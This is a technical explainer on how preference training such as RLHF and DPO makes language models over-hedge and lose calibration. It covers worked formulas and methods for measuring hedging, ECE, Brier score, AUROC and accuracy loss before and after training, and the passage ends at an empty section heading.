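# Over-hedging and loss of calibration in language models trained on human preferences, and how to constrain training to keep accuracy

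## What preference training does, and what calibration and hedging mean

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce answers that people, or another model standing in for people, rate above other answers. It turned text predictors into assistants, and most chatbots in use have gone through some form of it. It also changes how a model expresses doubt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the assistant InstructGPT, lists "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the model's remaining mistakes. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a model that describes images used "seems to be" and its variants 82 times on one benchmark before preference training and 315 times after. Other models state wrong answers with no sign of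 doubt. Preference training can also make the probabilities inside a model stop matching how often its answers are right, a change that does not show in the text.

### Pretraining and the log loss

Given any text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

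In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and compare each prediction with the token that follows. The log loss, also called cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, so a token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one given a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.61 nats. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

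Perplexity is the exponential of that average, and lower is better. A loss of 2.00 nats per token is a perplexity of 7.39, so the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 7.39 equally likely tokens at each step. A loss of 2.05 nats is a perplexity of 7.77, so an increase of only 0.05 nats raises perplexity by about 5%. Developers usually report held-out perplexity, which they compute on text kept out of training.

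A model gets the lowest expected log loss by giving each answer its true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model's leading answer to a certain kind of question is right 60% of the time, and there is only one alternative. If the model gives the leading answer a probability of 90%, its average loss is 0.98. At 70% the loss is 0.696, at 50% it is 0.693, and at 60% it is 0.673, the lowest possible. In general, if q is the true frequency and p is the model's probability, the expected loss is −q log p − (1−q) log(1−p), and its slope is zero only where p = q.

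This explains why pretrained models are often fairly well calibrated without being deliberately trained for it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is 70% confident but right 60% of the time. It could reduce its loss just by lowering its confidence, and long pretraining should make such an easy improvement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion with calculus. They scale all the probabilities above a threshold up or down and show that the slope of the loss equals the size of the model's miscalibration at that threshold, so the loss is not at its minimum unless that miscalibration is zero.

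However, the argument covers only corrections that a model can easily learn. To lower its confidence in an answer, a model must in effect have an estimate of that confidence before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence, but much less reliably calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering.

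### From demonstrations to preferences

A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good answers written by people and continue training the model on those answers, still with the log loss. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage.

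People usually find it easier to compare answers than to write them. In the next stage the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its loss on one pair of answers is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the rater preferred, y_l is the answer the rater rejected, and r is the score. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability that a rater prefers y_w. When the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by one point, the probability is 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss rises to 1.31 if the preferred answer trails by one point. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard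 model of paired comparisons.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the loss unchanged, so a score is not a probability that the answer is correct, or any other measure of truth. Correctness affects the scores only to the extent that raters noticed it and cared about it. Raters also disagree with each other. OpenAI's training labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were not trained on about 70% of the time.

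Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The whole sequence goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its standard objective, which training maximises, is

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

- π is the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to answer y after prompt x.
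- π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning.
- E is the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y that π generates.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over π's own answers of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models have identical distributions, and it grows when π puts a lot of probability where π_ref put little.
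- β is the price of moving away from the reference model. A larger β keeps the two closer together.

The second term is the KL penalty. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the most popular constraint, present in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate and discourages collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

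The best possible π under this objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the reference model's probabilities reweighted towards high reward. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and A scores 0.3 points higher. With β = 0.3, the probability of A rises to 80%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 97%. A higher score does not make A more likely to be correct, so if A was right 60% of the time before, it still is.

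Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to do without a separate reward model. They solved it for the reward, which gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two answers to one prompt that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

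This method, DPO, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. It doesn't sample new answers during training, so it is simpler and takes less compute. The reward is implicit in the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's, and it still comes from preferences.

Training on checkable answers replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the model's answers. In the simplest case described in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), the verifier returns 1 if the final answer to a maths problem matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The reward then depends directly on correctness, but a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

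Preference training produces answers that people prefer. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues also found that scores fell below GPT-3's on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), the sentence-completion test HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. They called this loss of ability an alignment tax, and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the training.

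### One question, four answers

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. For a language model, the confidence may be token confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its answer as it generates it, or stated confidence, which is the number or phrase it gives when asked how sure it is. Calibration is different from accuracy, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict which days will be wet.

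A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "perhaps" or "there is no single answer". Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, trace the idea to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that categories have vague boundaries and that hedges make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, defines hedging more broadly. Its rating instructions include opposing arguments and caveats as well as expressions of uncertainty, on a scale from 1 (a clear and direct argument) to 5 (a response in which it is hard to find any position). This broader definition suits political argument, where a second viewpoint may belong in the answer, but in answers to factual questions a second viewpoint is often padding.

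Suppose someone asks a model, "What is the capital of Australia?" Whether a reply is faulty depends on how often the model answers such questions correctly, so the table below covers two models with different accuracy rates.

| Reply | Model right on 95% of such questions | Model right on 60% of such questions |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | Fits | Overconfident |
| "Probably Canberra." | Hedges a little too much | Fits |
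| "Some would say Canberra, but views differ and there is no single answer." | Over-hedges badly | Over-hedges |
| "I don't know." | Abstains needlessly | Abstains, sensibly if a mistake would be costly |

A model over-hedges when it hedges more than its chance of being right warrants, and it is overconfident when it hedges less. Both terms describe a pattern across many answers. The weaker model is overconfident when it answers "Canberra" without hedging, even though that is correct, because its unhedged answers are wrong four times in ten.

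Abstention means declining to answer because of uncertainty, and it includes asking for missing information. It does not include refusing to help with something harmful, though the two can look alike. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed the key name from factual questions, so that one about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Their five models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of these prompts and answered the rest. The researchers scored the abstentions separately from wrong answers. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading would have given abstentions zero, which is why, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know" on most benchmarks.

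There are two standards for judging a hedge, and they can give different results. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compares the decisiveness of the wording with the model's own confidence, measured by how rarely other sampled answers contradict the one given. The definition of over-hedging above compares the wording with the actual chance of being right, which is what matters to the reader. If a model is 95% confident but right 60% of the time, "probably" informs the reader correctly even though it understates the model's confidence.

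A model can be overconfident in its probabilities and too timid in its wording at the same time. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gives each chosen answer a probability of 95%, but only 80 are right. Its probabilities are overconfident by 15 points. If it also words every answer as "possibly, though accounts differ", which a reader might take to mean about 50%, its wording understates its accuracy by 30 points. Preference training doesn't rule this out, because "possibly" is a token like any other. If raters like cautious prose, training can make that token more probable while also sharpening the probabilities of the answers that follow. Deleting the hedges from such a model's answers would leave its probabilities as overconfident as before.

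Measurements suggest that the confidence a model puts into words can differ from its internal probabilities. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked 13 models to mark their uncertainty in words and used agreement between repeated samples to compute the average internal confidence behind each phrase. Confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1, but the averages for different phrases were close together, so a model's choice of hedge carried little information about its confidence. Terranova and colleagues compared pretrained models from five families with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions generally had worse calibration in their internal probabilities but better calibration in their worded confidence. Worded confidence was still too high in some cases and too low in others.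 On questions with four options, it sometimes fell below the 25% that a blind guess would justify. This result pools many models, so it does not prove that any one of them combined underconfident wording with overconfident probabilities.

Hedges give some information about whether an answer is right. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. But about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and more than a third of the hedged answers were right.

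The preference-training objective rewards responses that raters like and penalizes distance from the reference model. It has no term for accuracy, calibration or directness, and a crude fix for one can damage another. Banning hedges, for example, makes a model more direct but hides its uncertainty, while rewarding every "I'm not sure" makes it less direct and overstates its uncertainty. A developer therefore has to raise preference ratings and still have a model that is right as often as before, gives probabilities that match its record, and answers directly, as with "Canberra", when it has good grounds to.

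## How to measure hedging, calibration and accuracy before and after training

To measure how preference training changed a model, a developer runs the same test on the reference model and the trained model, with the same questions, prompt, chat format, sampling temperature, length limit and grading rule. For each question, the developer records the answer, whether it was right, the model's confidence in it, and whether the model hedged or abstained. The accuracy test in step 4 uses these individual results because averages don't show which questions changed from right to wrong.

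Grading errors are easy to make and can look like changes in accuracy. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for picking the final answer out of one model's output, and the model's score on the GSM8K maths test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Preference training often changes the length and format of answers, so a rule written for the reference model's answers may fail on the trained model's and make accuracy appear to fall when it hasn't. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong from each model is a quick way to catch this.

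### Step 1: choose how to read confidence

Developers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, the confidence it states, or how often repeated samples agree. These measures often give different results.

Token confidence is the most direct measure. For multiple-choice questions, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, divide the probability of each option's letter by the total for all the letters. If a model gives A 36%, B 6%, C 2% and D 1%, the letters total 45%, and the confidence in A is 0.36/0.45, or 80%. The calculation ignores the other 55%, which went to tokens that aren't option letters, such as "The". This total is worth checking both before and after training, since training may change how readily a model replies with just a letter.

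The probability of a free-text answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls with length. Ten tokens at 90% each give an answer a probability of 35%. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which is 90% here. But neither figure is the probability of the answer's meaning. If a model splits its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", it is more confident in that answer than the figure for either wording suggests. Some services also don't supply token probabilities. The one that Sadi and colleagues used for their study of hedging left those fields empty on every call, so the researchers had to infer uncertainty from the text.

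Stated confidence can be measured in any model that follows instructions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), whose title gives its main finding, includes a usable prompt. The prompt is sent in a separate call after the model has answered, and it tells the model to reply only with a whole number from 0 to 100, "based on how likely your answer is to be correct".

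A model's stated confidence depends heavily on how one asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. The three formats ranked the questions in different orders, which suggests that they don't measure the same thing. The highest rank correlation between any two was 0.25, and the lowest was slightly negative. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero, so passing only made sense when the chance of being right was below two-thirds. About 87% of the numerical replies were 90 or higher, yet the models passed in 27% of those cases.

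Larger and newer models have a related problem. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that each model's three most common confidence scores made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those questions. For every model, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than the usual 0 to 100. A developer can use either scale, but using different scales before and after training would make the comparison worthless.

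Stated confidence can also be unusable if the "before" model is a raw pretrained model. Ghosh and colleagues had to drop a comparison between a pretrained Qwen model and its instruction-tuned version because the pretrained model used essentially two of the five labels. The model after supervised fine-tuning, the usual reference model, is a safer starting point.

To measure sample agreement, the developer asks the same question several times at a temperature above zero and counts how many of the extra samples support the original answer. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) took 20 extra samples per question in *MetaFaith* and noted that 10 are usually enough in similar set-ups. The extra samples multiply the computation the test needs, and free-text answers require another model to decide whether two of them agree. Agreement also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. For example,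 a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in all 20 samples would get the highest possible certainty score.

In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, stated confidence had almost no correlation with the signals from sampling and from inside the model (0.09 when pooled). Measuring one kind of confidence therefore reveals little about the others. Developers who want to know what training did to the model's probabilities can measure token confidence or sample agreement, while stated confidence is closer to what users see. It is better to measure both kinds if the budget allows.

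### Step 2: compute ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

To compute expected calibration error, the developer sorts the answers into bins by confidence. In each bin, the gap is the difference between average confidence and accuracy. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total.

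Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with 0.95 confidence and 40 with 0.55. It gets 45 right in the first group and 22 in the second, so its accuracy is 0.75 and 0.55. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

ECE has no sign, so an underconfident model can have the same score as an overconfident one. Average confidence minus accuracy distinguishes the two. Here it is 0.79 − 0.67 = +0.12, so the model is overconfident.

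The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In the example, each right answer at 0.95 adds 0.0025 and each wrong one adds 0.9025. At 0.55, the amounts are 0.2025 and 0.3025. The total is 23.55, and dividing by 100 gives 0.236. Lower scores are better, and like the log loss, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

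AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The example has 67 right answers and 33 wrong ones, which make 2,211 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 810 pairs and the same confidence in 1,071, so AUROC is (810 + 535.5)/2,211 = 0.61.

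The table compares this model with three others. Two give the same answers with different confidences, and one guesses at random.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 67% | 0.12 | 0.236 | 0.61 |
| Same answers, with 0.75 in place of 0.95 | 67% | 0 | 0.212 | 0.61 |
| Same answers, all at 0.67 | 67% | 0 | 0.221 | 0.50 |
| Random guesses among four options, all at 0.25 | 25% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |

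Three of the four have a perfect ECE, including the random guesser, an example from Xiao and colleagues. The guesser is always 25% confident and is right 25% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless. For this reason, *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting AUROC beside ECE.

The random guesser also has the best Brier score in the table, because squared errors are small when a model is nearly always wrong and gives low confidence. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found a real example. Of all the languages tested, Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese (42%), but its Brier score there was almost its best outside English. So if preference training changes accuracy, the Brier score can change for reasons unrelated to calibration.

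A decomposition from weather forecasting separates the causes:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each confidence group departs from overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy, so it doesn't depend on confidence. In the worked example, the three terms are 0.0240, 0.0096 and 0.2211. A model that gave every answer the average accuracy as its confidence would have a Brier score equal to the uncertainty term, 0.2211, which is better than the worked example's 0.236.

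Ghosh and colleagues applied the decomposition to 842 questions for which they had three kinds of calibrated confidence. One came from a probe, a small classifier that they trained on the model's internal activations.

| Kind of confidence | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
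| Sample agreement | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE but the worst resolution, because it stayed close to the average accuracy, much like the row in the earlier table where every answer has a confidence of 0.67. Choosing by ECE alone would have favored stated confidence, even though it was only half as good as sample agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tao and colleagues similarly found, across 80 models, that good calibration did not guarantee that a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

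A fall in AUROC is usually more worrying than a rise in ECE, because it is harder to repair. Relabelling the confidences after training can bring ECE to zero, as the second row of the earlier table shows, but no relabelling that keeps their order can raise AUROC. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it depends only on that order. A model that adds the same amount to every confidence keeps its AUROC, even though the confidences no longer match its accuracy.

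ECE also depends on how many bins the developer chooses. In a wide bin, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 0.62 confidence and gets 41 right, and gives 50 at 0.78 and gets 29 right. In a single bin from 0.6 to 0.8, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.7 gives an ECE of 0.20.

Narrow bins have the reverse problem, because a bin with few answers shows a gap by chance. If a bin holds 20 answers and each has exactly an 80% chance of being right, its accuracy will miss 80% by about 7 points on average. With 200 answers, it will miss by about 2. ECE counts these chance gaps as miscalibration, so small samples inflate it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that with 200 samples, a measured ECE of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the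 confidences were spread. The bias was worst for well-calibrated models, so if the reference model is well calibrated, its ECE would tend to be inflated more than the trained model's, making the damage from training look smaller than it is.

The bias also depends on accuracy, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the ranking of models can change with the version of ECE. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that the number of bins has to grow more slowly than the number of questions. It mentions a proposal to use the cube root of the number of questions as a guide, so that eight times as many questions would justify twice as many bins.

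None of this matters much when the miscalibration is large. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3's ECE outside English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for every choice of ten or more bins. But a difference of one or two points between the reference model and the trained model should appear with at least two bin counts, and in the reliability term, before anyone acts on it.

### Step 3: measure hedging as two rates

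The share of right answers that have a hedge rises when a model hedges too much, and the share of wrong answers without one rises when it hedges too little. These rates are more useful than a count of hedges, which can't show whether a model over-hedges because some answers should be hedged.

The invented figures below are for a model that answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, both before and after training. The last two columns show two possible results of the training.

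| | Before | After, result A | After, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a hedge | 80 of 800 (10%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Wrong answers without a hedge | 140 of 200 (70%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 92 of 200 (46%) |
| All answers with a hedge | 14% | 44% | 14% |
| AUROC of hedging as a sign of error | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Hedged answers that are right | 57% | 73% | 23% |

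In result A, the model hedges three times as often, but hedging rose by 30 percentage points on right and wrong answers alike, so a hedge separates them no better than before. The share of mistakes stated without a hedge fell from 70% to 40%, which might look like progress, but users also read 240 more hedged answers that were right. In result B, the total amount of hedging hasn't changed, but a hedge is now a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

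If each answer is labelled only as hedged or not hedged, AUROC is 0.5 plus half of the hedging rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right answers. In result A that is 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.40)/2 = 0.60. Sadi and colleagues coded the wording of answers on three levels and measured an AUROC of 0.56 for the five models they tested.

A model is probably over-hedging if its hedged answers are right nearly as often as its unhedged ones, or far more often than their wording implies. The first rate need not fall to zero, since many answers that deserve a "probably" will turn out right.

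Abstentions need their own count, but raters can mistake them for wrong answers. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the two raters had marked many replies that only asked for missing information as wrong answers. A later audit recoded 247 replies as abstentions. Both raters had scored 19 of these pure requests and had given each one the same incorrect label, so agreement between raters shows only that they applied the same rule.

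**Word lists.** The easiest way to find hedges is to search for words from a fixed list. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "perhaps", "probably", "unclear" and all forms of "seem" and "appear". The search matches whole words and skips a match if "not", "never" or a similar word comes in the three tokens before it.

Longer lists of hedging terms bring in words that don't make a statement less certain. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) combined two earlier lists into one of 536 terms. Three reviewers judged that only 386 of them made a statement less certain, while 46, such as "definitely", made it more certain and 104 did neither.

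Word lists also misclassify sentences because they ignore context. In *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, Chen (2026) had a language model reclassify 547 sentences from interviews with the investor Ray Dalio that a word list had marked as certain. The model disagreed on 41%, and it classified most of those as hedged. One of them contained the phrase "never absolutely totally confident". In another, the word list had counted "certain" twice, once in "a certain body" and once in "a certain degree". Chen had no human labels for these sentences, so the 41% measures only how often the two methods disagreed, but the examples strongly suggest that the word list was wrong.

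A short list avoids some of these mistakes but misses more hedges. The worst reply in the Canberra example, which ends "there is no single answer", contains none of the hedge words listed in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. A developer using that list would count the reply as a direct answer.

**Model judges.** Another language model can instead read each answer and score how decisive it sounds, usually from 0 to 1. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) introduced this kind of score because a yes-or-no label does not distinguish "almost certainly" from "possibly". A judge can also recognise a hedge that uses no typical hedge word.

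A judge's scores depend on its prompt, however. Liu and colleagues rewrote 300 answers to include hedge phrases that people had already rated for decisiveness, and compared those ratings with the judges' scores. Scores from their best combination of judge and prompt had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, compared with 0.21 for the set-up from the 2024 paper. Liu and Cohan later ran a similar check on 1,760 sentences covering 16 hedge phrases.

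Tao and colleagues found that their judge tended to score malformed answers from small models as uncertain. These answers were often wrong, so the small models seemed to signal their mistakes well, although they had only failed to follow instructions.

A language model judge is the better instrument for a before-and-after comparison, provided that someone checks it against a few hundred hand-labelled answers from each of the two models. Both sets are needed because a judge that classifies the reference model's answers correctly may misclassify the trained model's, which can differ in style. The judge's input should not show which model wrote an answer or whether the answer is right. A second judge from another company is a useful extra check, although two judges can make the same mistake, as human raters can.

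### Step 4: test for lost accuracy with a margin set in advance

To show that a change preserved accuracy, a developer has to set a margin before seeing the results, then test whether the data rule out a loss larger than that margin. Developers often report that a change caused "no significant loss" of accuracy, but with few enough test questions, that is true of almost any change. As Singh points out, failing to detect a difference is not evidence that two models are equivalent.

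The margin should be smaller than any loss that would matter in practice. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used 3 percentage points, or about 16 of 542 programming tasks. The smallest gain from replacing a 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one was 5.2 points, so any loss within the margin was smaller than the loss from using the smaller model. Preference training usually needs a smaller margin because developers repeat it and small losses add up.

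How many questions the test needs depends mostly on whether both models answer the same ones. Suppose accuracy is about 80% and the developer wants a 95% confidence interval of ±1 point around the difference. If each model answers its own set of n questions, the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2/n, and

n = 1.96² × 0.32 / 0.01² ≈ 12,300 questions per model.

If both models answer the same questions, those that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Only the flips matter, meaning the questions where one model is right and the other wrong. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that when accuracy hasn't changed, the variance of the difference is simply the flip rate divided by n. With a flip rate of 6%,

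n = 1.96² × 0.06 / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 questions.

For example, on a test of 2,300 questions, the trained model might get 78 wrong that the reference model got right, and 60 right that the reference model got wrong. Accuracy would have fallen by 18/2,300, or 0.78 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.51. Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which treats the 138 changes as fair coin tosses. The probability of 78 or more losses by chance is about 7%, so the loss would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

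Testing against the margin gives a different result. By convention, the developer uses the lower end of the 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance of error in the direction of a larger loss. That lower end is −0.78 − 1.645 × 0.51 = −1.62 points. Because the data are compatible with a loss of 1.6 points, the model fails a one-point margin, though it would pass a two-point one.

A developer planning such a test may want more than 2,300 questions. Even if training did no harm at all, a test of that size would confirm it within one point only about six times in ten. Singh's formula for an 80% chance of success gives

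n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.06 / 0.01² ≈ 3,700.

Halving the margin would require four times as many.

The 6% flip rate is an assumption, and training could easily produce a higher one. Kübler and colleagues give about 10% as typical for models after compression, which changes a model less than most training does. At that rate, the ±1 interval requires about 3,800 questions. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found paired standard errors between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones. At 91%, using the same questions for both models reduces the number needed by only about a sixth. A pilot run of a few hundred questions will show where a particular model falls in this range.

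Benchmarks with related questions need still more. DROP, one of the reading tests on which InstructGPT fell below GPT-3, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP. Underestimated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that those reported in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

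Some flips happen only because the model samples a different answer each time. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest detectable difference between two models falls from 11 points to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging. Miller warns against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test.

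Sometimes a benchmark is too small. At a flip rate of 6%, 500 questions give an interval of ±2.1 points, which is too wide for a one-point margin. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) calls on researchers to state the smallest detectable difference. Calculating it before the run also helps them avoid tests that are too small to be conclusive.

### How often developers report calibration

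Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3. All nine gave results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no figure for calibration. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 described how RLHF had affected calibration, but later releases did not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense meant the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

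They argue that calibration should become a standard criterion for evaluating any language model. Two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one gives low confidence to its mistakes. Developers also train for what they measure, so an unmeasured property can get worse without anyone noticing. Measuring calibration takes little extra work, because the usual metrics need only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong judgement for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide both. They propose reporting a calibration score with every benchmark result, and want reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in method.

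The argument is convincing for multiple-choice questions, short answers, maths and code. For open-ended writing, as they concede, researchers have not settled how to define an answer's confidence or correctness. Calibration figures added to a results table would also be less comparable than they look. One laboratory might report the ECE of token confidence in 10 bins and another the ECE of stated confidence in 15, and the evidence in steps 1 and 2 suggests that these figures could differ widely even for the same model.

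Developers could avoid this problem by publishing the record for each question, which would let anyone compute every measure in the same way. They rarely do so. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent, and none included per-question results for the tasks it was based on.

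## Why a model's answer probabilities lose calibration in preference training

Preference training raises the probability of whichever answer scores best. If the leading answer to some kind of question is right 60% of the time, reward is highest when the model gives that answer almost every time, so the answer's probability climbs towards 100% while its accuracy stays near 60%. The objective itself causes this sharpening, which would happen even if raters never made a mistake. Supervised fine-tuning and the chat format can also damage calibration, though studies differ on how much each contributes.

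### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt x, the KL-penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Because r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

The terms in square brackets are positive but don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), gives a probability distribution:

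π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible π is π*.

Comparing two answers removes Z(x) and shows more clearly what training does:

log[ π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) ] = log[ π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x) ] + ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) / β

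Training adds the difference in reward, divided by β, to the log odds of A against B. If the reference model was calibrated, its odds already matched the evidence, so any addition moves the odds away from the evidence. In practice, training usually stops short of the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

### How 60% becomes 98.8%

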